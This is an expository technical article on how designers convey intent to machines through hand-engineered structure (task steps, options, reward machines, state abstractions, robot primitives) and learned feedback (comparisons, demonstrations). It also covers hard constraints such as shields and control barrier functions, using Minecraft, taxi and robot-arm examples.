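# Hand-Engineered Structure and Learned Feedback as Ways of Conveying Human Intent to Machines

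## In what ways can people tell a machine what they want?

People who build a robot, a game-playing program or a self-driving car can tell it what they want in two broad ways. They can use hand-engineered structure, which means writing the behaviour they want into the design through task steps in a fixed order, limits that the machine may not cross, or a simplified description of the world that keeps only what the designers think matters. They can also use learned feedback, which means supplying signals from which the machine learns, such as scores, recordings of someone doing the task, or judgments that one attempt was better than another. Many systems combine the two. People use both methods to try to convey their intent, which is what they want the system to do, including whatever they never wrote down.

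Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The agent is whatever acts, such as a robot or the program that controls a game character. A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in it. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A reward function gives a number to each step of behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to make the total as high as possible.

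*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest task set in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The agent starts in a village and must build a pen beside one of the houses, then get two animals of the same kind into it. Entrants received a description of the task in words and no reward function. The agent observes only the picture on the screen, and its actions are key presses and mouse movements. Its policy chooses these actions from the pictures twenty times a second.

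A one-sentence description leaves out a lot. The organisers of the 2022 contest wrote fuller rules, which *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints. The pen needs a gate that players can use and may hold only one species, and the agent must not take animals from existing pens, damage houses or farms, or attack villagers. Most people would say the shorter version already meant all this. The pen is also meant to let the player breed the animals.

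### Five ways to ask for a pen

The most direct way is to write down the steps. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) used six steps for penning animals. The agent wanders until an image classifier detects open ground, builds the pen there, walks to the nearest animal it has seen, holds out food, leads the animals back, then steps away and ends the run. These steps fix the order and the method but omit parts of the goal. The agent starts building when it finds a flat area of about six blocks by six, with no condition about a house. The classifier has a single label for pigs, horses, cows, sheep and chickens, so no step checks that the two animals match.

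A constraint is a condition that behaviour must satisfy regardless of reward, such as "never break a block that belongs to a house". It rules out one kind of damage in every village the agent visits, but it does not specify the task, since an agent that stands still also satisfies it. To enforce the constraint, some part of the system has to recognise house blocks in the picture.

With a hand-written reward, the designer specifies the goal but not how to reach it. For example, an agent might earn ten points once two animals of one kind stand inside a closed fence within five blocks of a house. An agent that empties a villager's pen to fill its own would still earn all ten, because the reward doesn't depend on where the animals came from. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) write in *BEDD* that to specify a reward precisely, designers must list in advance every outcome and limit they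 care about. Simpler quantities are easy to count but make poor training targets. Human players make roughly 20 to 40 right-clicks while building a pen, so clicks are a fair sign that someone is placing blocks, but an agent trained to maximise clicks would learn to click whether or not it built a pen.

Preference comparisons require less of the person, who watches two videos and picks the better one. The judge can react to things that nobody thought to write down, but the choice doesn't record the reason for it. Someone who picks the video with a gated pen near a house might like the gate, the location, or the fact that the agent didn't fall in the water. Comparisons also often end without a preference. In the 2022 contest, 404 of the 914 comparisons on the pen task were draws. The contest used these judgments to rank finished agents rather than train them, but training comparisons take the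 same form.

Demonstrations provide the most detailed record. The BEDD collection holds 2,708 recordings of people doing the pen task, averaging 119 seconds and about 2,400 state-action pairs each. The recordings don't mark which of those pairs mattered. If a player pens two sheep to the left of a door, the choice of sheep and the choice of the left side look equally deliberate. The recordings also stop before any breeding starts. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes the same problem of interpretation for a robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop and a person. A single demonstrated path is consistent with wanting to stay near the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or follow a curve.

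### What acts at run time and what acts through training

The five ways differ in when they affect the system. Structure constrains behaviour while the system runs. Feedback changes the policy during training and affects later behaviour only through that change.

The agent that Goecks and colleagues built combines hand-engineered structure with learned feedback, and both draw on the same set of human recordings. The team used the recordings to train a navigation policy, which selects movements in villages that no demonstrator saw. For the building step, the agent replays the exact key presses that a human used to build a pen. Although this recording began as a demonstration, it counts as structure because it acts as a fixed script, and the classification depends on how a signal affects behaviour rather than where it came from.

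In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction among the programs that language models now write for robots. Some of these programs are the robot's policy. Their code determines what the arm does by calling primitives, which are ready-made functions such as "segment the pot" or "close the gripper". Others only help to train a policy, by producing rewards, practice tasks or simulated worlds. An engineer who edits a run-time rule can read what it requires and changes the robot's behaviour from the next run on, whereas editing a training signal means training again and then watching the agent to find out what it learned.

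Reward shaping has features of both approaches. The designer adds hand-written reward terms that make a task easier to learn, such as a tenth of a point for each fence placed and half a point when an animal starts to follow. These terms draw on the same knowledge as the six steps, but they affect behaviour only through optimisation. If the agent learns to collect the points without finishing the pen, nothing at run time prevents it from doing so.

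*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) prompts a language model to write reward code that supplements a programmer's task reward, so that the agent does the task the way a particular user prefers. The code can take as input the subtask the agent has just finished and the one it picks next, so it can reward the agent for following the user's preferred order of work. The agent can still break that order, whereas a state machine would enforce it.

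### Every signal as a choice

Scores, videos and sentences look too different to compare. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put them on one footing by treating each signal as a choice that a person made from a set of options. Their model gives the probability of that choice:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here C is the set of options and c is the one the person chose. The sum runs over every option c′ in C, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The function r is the reward the person has in mind, and it scores whole trajectories, meaning complete runs of behaviour. Options such as sentences and button presses are not trajectories, so the grounding function ψ translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. Where an option stands for many behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The number β measures how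 reliably the person picks the better option.

| Signal | Options, C | Behaviour each option stands for, ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two videos | What the agent does in each video |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task that the person could have shown | That way of doing it |
| Instruction in words | The sentences the person could have used | Any behaviour that fits the sentence, all equally likely |
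| Hand-written reward | The reward functions the designer could have written | What the agent does in its training worlds when it optimises that function |
| Off switch | Press it, or leave the agent alone | Stop and stay put, or carry on |

Suppose a person chooses between two videos of pens with true rewards of 2 and 1. At β = 0 they pick at random. They choose the better video 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3, and this rate approaches 100% as β grows without limit. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, long used in statistics for paired comparisons. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that people settle for "good enough" and fall short of the best option by some average amount. Of all the distributions that fit this assumption, the exponential one adds the least extra information.

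The machine then uses the formula in reverse to infer the reward from the choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that someone with that reward would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results to sum to one. It can combine signals of different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each signal depends only on the reward and not on the other signals. If β is infinite, the calculation reduces to the requirement that the chosen option have at least as much reward as every alternative. Jeon and colleagues call such requirements constraints, though they limit which reward functions remain possible, not what the agent can do.

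On this view, a hand-written reward is one more piece of evidence about what a person wants. Shah and colleagues argue that the problems with written rewards stem from the usual practice of treating the reward as the sole definition of correct behaviour. The model also explains why people do not take instructions literally. An agent told "don't harm the village" could comply by doing nothing, but a person who wanted nothing done would have given a different instruction.

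The model's weak point is C, the set of options the person chose from. These options are known when someone compares two videos, but the machine has to guess them when someone gives a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward. If a player pens chickens because there are no cows in sight, a machine that assumes cows were available will conclude that the player prefers chickens. Later work still uses the model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of signal, including ratings and corrections, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

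### How much one signal can carry

Suppose a machine is given only the one-sentence pen task. The task leaves three questions open: whether the pen needs a gate, whether a stray animal of another species may stay inside, and whether villagers' animals may be used. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible intents. If all eight are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

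A comparison has two possible answers and so gives at most one bit, as Hwang and colleagues also note. A well-chosen pair makes the person choose between speed and one feature they may or may not want. For example, the agent fits a gate in one video, and in the other it skips the gate and finishes sooner. Someone who wants the gate picks the slower run and someone who doesn't care picks the faster one, so either answer rules out four of the eight intents. Identifying a single intent therefore takes at least three comparisons, and three are enough only if every pair is this well chosen and every answer is correct. When the person picks the better video 73% of the time, an answer gives about 0.16 bits. Draws also reduce the information gained. If the 404 draws in the contest carried no information, the pen comparisons averaged at most 0.56 bits each.

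A designer can write a constraint that the pen must have a gate, hold one species, and contain no animal from a villager's pen. This rules out seven intents at once. A narrower rule about villagers' pens alone would rule out four, no more than a good comparison does. A constraint can convey more than a comparison because the designer picks it from a very large number of possible rules, and a choice among n options can carry up to log₂ n bits. The drawback is that the designer has to think of all three points beforehand, whereas a judge only has to notice a stolen sheep on the screen.

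Spoken complaints fall somewhere between hand-engineered structure and learned feedback. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) models a user as having a set of hard requirements that the learner cannot see. After each attempt, the user's remark may reveal a requirement that the attempt broke, and the learner narrows its search to behaviour that meets every requirement found so far.

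A single demonstration could in principle settle all three points. A player who fits the gate, leads the stray pig out and walks past the villagers' pens to fetch wild sheep has turned down a quicker option each time. These choices show what the player wants only if the player knew about the shortcuts and wasn't acting out of habit. Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons in small grid worlds, using simulated people who never made mistakes. Demonstrations narrowed the candidate rewards fastest at first, but then levelled off, and comparisons were better for refining what was left.

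## How is intent built into task steps, primitives and state descriptions?

A designer who divides a task into steps must decide what the agent does in each step and what makes it move to the next. The simplest way to write this down is as a finite state machine, which is a set of steps, exactly one of them active at a time, with a rule for every permitted move between them. The six steps that Goecks and colleagues wrote for penning animals form such a machine. While the step for leading animals is active, the agent follows only that step's instructions, and it moves on only when the condition for leaving the step is met. These steps and rules contain the designer's wishes about order and method. A wish that is not written into them, such as leaving villagers' animals alone, has no effect on what the agent does.

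### Subtasks with a start, a policy and an end

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced a more flexible unit, the option. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step.) An option consists of an initiation set of states where it may start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening doors can start only where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends once the door is open. A hand-written policy for docking a robot with its charger needs to cover only the states where the charger is in sight, because the option cannot start anywhere else and stops if the charger drops out of view. A higher-level policy chooses among options as an ordinary policy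 chooses among actions.

Part of the intent can go into an option's initiation set. In the pen task, an option for leading an animal could start only if the animal is not inside a villager's fence. This works as long as the agent can act only through options. If it can also choose single key presses, it can rebuild the forbidden behaviour one press at a time. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, explains that with single actions available, learning converges to the best policy overall, but it is hard to say how much the options speed up learning, and they can slow it down.

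Options in this simple form require the designer to write the whole policy for each subtask. In Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, the programmer writes only a test for when the subtask is over, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward that ranks the possible endings. The agent learns the subtask's policy from experience.

### The taxi

Dietterich's example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger and put the passenger down. It loses one point for every action, gains 20 for a delivery, and loses a further ten for an illegal pickup or putdown. The taxi has 25 possible positions, the passenger has five (the four squares and the taxi itself), and there are four destinations, which makes 500 states.

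The hierarchy's top task, Root, calls Get and Put. Get drives to the passenger and picks them up, and Put drives to the destination and sets them down. Both call Navigate(t), which drives to the marked square t using only the four moves.

A standard learner without a hierarchy, known as flat Q-learning, stores one number for each state and action: the total reward it expects if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. That comes to 500 × 6 = 3,000 numbers. MAXQ splits each such number in two:

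Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the current subtask, s the state and a the action or smaller subtask that comes next. V is the reward expected while a runs. C, the completion function, is the reward expected between the end of a and the end of i. When a is itself a subtask, V splits again in the same way.

Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger and the trip takes seven moves. With the pickup and drop-off, that makes ten actions at −1 each, and the delivery earns 20, so the state's value is 10. MAXQ gets the same value by adding −1 for the next move, 0 for the rest of Navigate, −1 for the pickup that completes Get, and 12 for the rest of Root.

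| Values stored | Hierarchy alone | Hierarchy with state abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward of the six actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Completing Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completing Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completing Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completing Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

On its own, the hierarchy needs more than four times the storage of flat learning. Leaving irrelevant details out of each subtask saves storage. The moves needed to reach a given square don't depend on the passenger's location or destination, so Navigate needs only four actions × 25 positions × four targets = 400 values. Every move subtracts one point, so one number per direction replaces 500. When Get ends, the taxi is always at the passenger's starting square, and what remains for Root depends only on that square and the destination, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 cases. Put finishes the job, so Root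 stores no values for what follows it.

The 16-case saving holds only if the agent values points now and later equally. If later rewards count for less, the length of the drive to the passenger also matters, so the agent must again track the taxi's starting position. Flat learning cannot use any of these savings, because each value it learns covers the whole trip. In Dietterich's experiments, the hierarchy with state abstraction learned much faster than flat Q-learning.

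### What the best policy in a hierarchy can miss

A hierarchy restricts which policies a machine can learn. It can rule out policies nobody wants. For example, a taxi that is navigating cannot try to put its passenger down between stops, so it doesn't spend time learning not to. But the hierarchy may also rule out the best policy. The six-step pen routine builds the pen first and then looks for animals. If two sheep are already grazing beside a house, it would be quicker to build the fence around them, but the routine doesn't allow this, and further training of its navigation policy cannot change that.

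MAXQ can also miss the best policy even when the hierarchy permits it, because it looks for a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own measure, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich illustrates the problem with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. One subtask is to leave the room and another is to reach the goal. If the pseudo-reward is the same for both doors, the robot takes the nearer one. But the goal is two steps from the upper door and six from the lower one, so a robot that starts two steps nearer to the lower door goes out that way and walks two steps further than it needs to.

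Setting the pseudo-reward to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one removes the error. But to choose those numbers, the programmer must know how far each door is from the goal, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich accepts the loss because it lets the agent solve each subtask without regard to which task called it. Get and Put can then share one Navigate subtask, and the state abstractions in the table depend on this independence.

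Ending conditions are also easy to get wrong. A designer might end the second room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, which seems to match the first subtask. A door is closer than the goal from most squares, so the robot steps back into the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever. Dietterich fixed this by counting only reaching the goal as a success, and warns that such mistakes are harder to avoid in larger problems.

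### Steps written into the reward

A designer can also put the steps into the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a finite state machine that rewards the agent without restricting its actions. The designer first chooses a vocabulary of events, such as "has reached the coffee", and a labelling function returns the events that are true after each action. The machine begins in a fixed starting state. One rule determines its next state from the current state and the returned events, and another determines which reward function to use in each state.

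In one example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking the decorations along the way. The machine stays in its first state until the agent reaches the coffee, then moves to its second. Reaching the office in the second state ends the run and earns one point. Stepping on a decoration at any time ends the run and earns nothing. The agent's policy takes both the machine's state and the agent's position as inputs, because the right moves in the same corridor differ before and after the agent collects the coffee.

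Because the learner can read the machine, it can work out what reward an action would have earned in every machine state, including those it was not in. A single walk through the building can therefore train it on both stages. But like any reward, the machine does not stop a badly trained agent from walking into a decoration at run time.

One machine state is enough for any reward that depends only on the latest step. With more states, the reward can depend on the past, as long as a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can describe the relevant histories. A machine for the pen task could give a reward only when the second animal matches the first. It would use events such as "a sheep enters the pen" and "a cow enters the pen", and would need a separate "one animal inside" state for each species. It could not check that equal numbers of sheep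 and cows had passed through a gate over a run of any length, because that requires counting without limit.

The vocabulary of events matters more in practice than this limit on counting. If no event stands for taking an animal out of a villager's pen, a machine built on that vocabulary cannot withhold the reward when the agent does this. If the event exists but the labelling function misses half the cases, the agent still collects the reward in those cases.

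### State descriptions that leave things out

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each full state to a simpler one, so that the agent treats all states that map to the same simpler state alike. In an example from *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, someone deciding how to walk from the bedroom to the kitchen does not need to think about where the car is. A designer who leaves the car out of the state description is claiming that nothing the agent should do in this task depends on the car.

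Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted state abstractions, which merge states, by what the merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, restates the results. Planning computes a policy from a known model of the task, and Q-learning learns one by trial and error.

| Merged states must share | Does planning keep the best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
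|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and the chances of moving to each merged group | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the stored values may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The last row can lead an agent to choose badly even though it preserves the best action in every state, because planning and learning work out the value of one state from the values of its neighbours. Suppose an agent at a junction can enter either of two rooms or take a sure 6 points and stop. In both rooms the best action is to walk forward, which earns 10 points in the first and nothing in the second. The last row allows the rooms to merge, and if the agent visits them equally often, the merged room appears to be worth 5.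 The agent therefore takes the 6 points instead of the 10 it could have earned in the first room.

Walsh and colleagues show why it matters what a state description preserves, using a small grid world whose states have four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action requires both coordinates and the colour, because the cost of repainting depends on the current colour. Preserving only the best action and its value requires just the coordinates, since repainting is never the best action. Preserving the best action alone requires one coordinate, but standard planning with that description produces a worse policy.

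The pen agent's image classifier is also a state abstraction, since it has one label for all farm animals. When the pen holds one sheep, the agent should lead in the nearest loose animal if it is a sheep and walk past it if it is a cow. If the two situations are otherwise identical, the agent's description of them is the same, so it must act the same way in both and will be wrong in at least one. If the five kinds of animal were equally common and randomly mixed, an agent that always took the nearest one would get a matching pair one time in five. In a village where each kind keeps to its own field, the fault would seldom cause a mismatch.

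This abstraction fails every test in the table if the reward requires matching animals. The tests do not catch the loss of a variable that the reward also ignores. Suppose two states differ only in whether the loose sheep in front of the agent is wild or has just come out of a villager's pen. The ten-point reward for a finished pen does not depend on where the animals came from, so the two states have the same rewards, future and best action, and every row of the table allows a designer to merge them. The agent's state description then no longer records that the sheep belongs to a villager, so the agent cannot tell which animal to return. The guarantees are about the reward as written, and they cover the intent only as far as that reward expresses it.

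Learned feedback cannot repair such an omission by itself. A person comparing two videos may well give the run with the stolen sheep a lower rating. If the agent's state description includes gates, training on that judgment could teach it not to open villagers' gates, but not to treat the two loose sheep differently, because the policy receives the same input for both.

### Primitives, from single calls to macros

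The primitives that a robot program calls add another kind of structure. Li and colleagues describe a range of ways for a language model to direct a robot. At one end, SayCan uses a language model to score a fixed menu of trained skills, and the robot carries out the best one. At the other end, Code as Policies uses the model to write a program that combines perception, geometry and movement, with its own loops and conditions. A primitive that does more leaves fewer decisions to the program that calls it.

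In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a program's success comes from the primitives by having 12 language models write control programs for simulated robot arms. A high-level primitive, or macro, might find a named object and work out how to grasp it. With low-level calls, the program has to outline the object in the camera image, calculate its position, choose a grasp and solve for the joint angles that reach it. The programs were tested on seven tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, re-stacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing one from arm to arm. Each task ran 100 times at each of the tiers below.

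| Tier | Primitives | Information for the model | Programs per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Macros | Exact object positions from the simulator | One |
| S2 | Macros | Positions estimated from camera data | One |
| S3 | Low-level | Camera data, with examples of how to use the calls | One |
| S4 | Low-level | Camera data, with only a description of each call | One |
| M1 | Macros | As S2, plus printed output and error messages | Several |
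| M2 | Macros | As M1, plus the camera image after each attempt | Several |
| M3 | Macros | As M1, plus a written account of what changed in the scene | Several |
| M4 | Low-level | As M3, plus examples of how to use the calls | Several |

Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1. Programs built on low-level calls also crashed more often, but this accounts for only part of the difference. Programs that human experts wrote with the same primitives succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average, and no model matched that rate in a single attempt at S4. The comparison favours the humans, because they ran and debugged their scripts before the measured trials, while the models wrote one program without seeing anything run. The humans were also seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience.

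The tiers also differ in more than their primitives. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *CodeActionBench* that CaP-X varies perception, examples and feedback along with abstraction, so the effect of each is hard to isolate. The step from S1 to S2 changes only perception, and the step from S3 to S4 only removes the examples. The primitives change between S2 and S3, but S3 also adds examples. If examples help, the drop from S2 to S3 understates how much the macros contributed.

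### The ceiling that macros impose

Fu and colleagues argue that macros raise success but limit what a program can express. Each macro contains its author's decisions about how to see, measure and move, and a program can only rearrange those decisions. Li and colleagues give the illustrative example of a robot whose grasp routine aims at the centre of a moka pot's outline, so its fingers close on air beside the handle. An agent that can rewrite the routine aims at the handle instead. If the routine were a macro that the agent could not edit and that took only the pot's name as input, no sequence of calls would change where the robot aimed. In the CaP-X trials, models with low-level calls wrote programs that tried one way of finding an object and switched to another when it failed, which the fixed macros did not allow. High scores with macros can also hide a model's weakness in the geometry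 that the macros handle for it.

Repeated attempts made up for much of the missing structure. Printed output and error messages improved most models' results. Adding raw camera images made results worse, perhaps because models rarely train on code and pictures of physical work together. A written description of what had changed in the scene worked best. Gemini 3 Pro, using low-level calls with that description and several attempts, beat its single-attempt score with macros and could match its score with macros and several attempts. This is good evidence that feedback during a run can replace human-made macros, but it comes from only one model, the strongest of the 12. That model also still had usage examples and human-built tools for segmentation and motion planning.

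The team then let the models build their own macros. Gemini 3 Pro picked out recurring helper functions from the successful S3 programs of all 12 models, producing a library of nine. An agent with this library, written scene descriptions and several candidate programs per turn matched or beat the expert-written code on four of the seven tasks. Because the library came from solutions to the same seven tasks, this does not show that it would help on others. On a separate task, picking up a radio with a wheeled humanoid robot, the agent succeeded in 14 of 25 trials and the human-written script in nine. The script often failed when the robot drove too close and lost sight of the radio, whereas the agent backed off to get a better view.

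Training with feedback can also teach a model which human-written primitives to call and when, while the primitives themselves stay fixed. Fu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by rewarding it when its programs completed a task in simulation. Its success rate rose from 25% to 80% at lifting a cube, from 4% to 44% at stacking, and from 30% to 93% at wiping a spill. On a real robot arm, the trained model lifted the cube in 84% of trials and stacked cubes in 76%.

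Other results support the value of feedback during a run. In ASPIRE, a system that Li and colleagues discuss, the agent can inspect camera images from before and after each call, re-run its repairs and save the ones that work. Together, these features raised average success on a benchmark of altered household tasks from 14% to 62%. Newer models also need less help from primitives. Lyu and colleagues withheld depth sensing, specialist vision models and ready-made grasps, and gave nine combinations of model and supporting software three attempts at each of 25 tasks. Success ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. The models in CaP-X are about a year older, but its tasks are different, so the scores are not directly comparable.

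Errors in primitives affect every program that relies on them. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, point out that such programs usually accept a perception primitive's output without checking it, and that failure rates compound along a chain of calls. If failures are independent, ten calls that each work 95% of the time all succeed in only about 60% of runs. A call can also succeed while the task fails. In some of the failed attempts in Lyu and colleagues' trials, the arm reached the position specified in the program, but the object was not where the task required it to be.

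## What do hard constraints guarantee?

Unlike task steps and primitives, a constraint leaves the method open. Engineers write constraints in three main forms. A constrained decision process limits the average cost of a policy, a shield replaces any action that could lead to a broken rule, and a control barrier function limits how fast a moving system may approach danger.

### A limit on average cost

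A constrained decision process scores each step twice, once for reward and once for cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard form:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. R is the reward for a step and C is its cost, such as 1 for each collision. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The sums cover every step of a run, E is the average over runs, and d is the designer's limit.

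Training usually combines the two scores into one objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost. Training changes the policy to increase L. It also raises λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) describes learning λ alongside the policy as the most common approach. Because λ is learned, the designer can set a limit on collisions per run without guessing how many points each collision should lose.

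The limit allows any pattern of collisions with a low enough average. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit d is 0.01 collisions per run and a child is in the room in one run out of 100. A robot that hits the child once in each of those runs, and never hits anything else, meets the limit.

During training, even the average may exceed d. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm aims to stay near the limit after every update, and they prove that the new policy's cost is at most

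d + √(2m) · γ · ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where m limits how much one update may change the policy, and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from acting once as the new policy does and then following the old one. With m = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is d + 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing. In practice the algorithm stayed much closer to its limits on simulated walking robots.

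This limit acts only through training, as does a reward that ends the episode after a collision. A policy that stayed within the limit in its training rooms may therefore exceed it in a different building.

### Rules that hold at every step

A stricter constraint applies to each step of each run. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write it as

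P(c(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0) = 1 for every t

where xₜ is the state, uₜ is the action, and the function c is positive whenever the two together break the rule. A limit on average cost amounts to the same thing if d is zero and costs are never negative. But the average cost can then never fall below the limit, so λ can only rise or stay where it is, and training may stop while some cost remains.

A shield enforces such a rule at run time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank whose controller learns to save energy. The tank must always hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres, and the inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The designer writes these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and adds a rough model of the tank. In this model, an open valve lets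 in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out.

An algorithm then treats the problem as a game. The shield picks actions, and the environment responds in any way the model allows. The algorithm computes W, the set of states from which the shield can keep the rules forever, whatever the environment does. At run time the shield applies one test:

executed action = a, if next(q, l, a) is in W; otherwise some a′ for which next(q, l, a′) is in W

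Here a is the agent's chosen action and l is the latest observation. The shield's state q tracks the rules and the model, and the function "next" gives the next state. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment. But the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres, so the shield blocks opening at any level above 93.

A shield can protect the system during and after training, but it has to stay on. If the agent receives the replacement action's reward, it has no reason to stop choosing the forbidden action. The proof that a shield works assumes that the environment behaves as the model allows. If higher water pressure raised the inflow to three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add nine litres and overflow the tank.

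### Braking before it is too late

Shields of this kind work with a finite set of states, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe such a system by ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the control input, such as acceleration. The function f describes how the system moves without control, and g how the control changes that motion. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at their boundary and negative outside it. This h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available u satisfies

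ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. A system that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore remains safe. If an existing controller or learned policy proposes the command k(x), a filter can replace it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition:

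u* = the u that minimises ½‖u − k(x)‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Suppose a robot moves at v = 2 m/s towards an obstacle at distance D and can brake at b = 4 m/s². It needs v² ÷ 2b = 0.5 m to stop. The obvious choice, h = D, fails because h is still positive at 0.3 m, when no command can prevent a collision. Ames and colleagues describe a way to find a better h. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, here full braking, and sets h to the smallest distance that would remain if the manoeuvre began now:

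h = D − v² ÷ 2b

With α(h) = 2h, the filter requires the following of a robot travelling at 2 m/s:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 | Speed up by at most 2 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | Hold speed or brake |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 | Brake at 2.8 m/s² or harder |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Brake at the full 4 m/s² |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 | None, since it would take 4.4 m/s² |

An error in sensing removes the guarantee. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.1 m, a robot that starts full braking at a reading of 0.5 m has only 0.4 m left and hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. A designer who knows the largest possible sensor error can restore the guarantee by subtracting that error from every reading. A slippery floor that halves the braking also removes the guarantee, because it doubles the stopping distance to 1 m. Ames and colleagues note that if noise pushes the system out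 of the safe set, the condition drives it back. This helps when a car has drifted over a lane marking, but not when a robot has already hit someone.

### A proof and its assumptions

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much sensing matters by adding a barrier filter, AEGIS, to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. A second model identifies the most critical obstacle, and depth cameras locate it. The software encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, and the filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart. The paper proves that the gripper never touches the obstacle if the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects.

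Hu and colleagues' benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 32 simulated scenes, each with a household object beside the target or in the arm's path. The VLA model π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes on its own and in 68.9% with the filter. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the system misidentified, mislocated or modeled as too small, and to parts of the arm that the barrier did not cover. These collisions do not contradict the theorem, because its assumptions did not hold in those cases.

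*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that control the arm by writing and running programs, in the same scenes. Their prompt prohibited touching the obstacle, and they mentioned it in their written reasoning. They could also call a VLA and reuse stored skills, but still disturbed the obstacle in 56% to 66% of episodes. They often replayed the skills unchanged, even though the skills came from scenes without obstacles.

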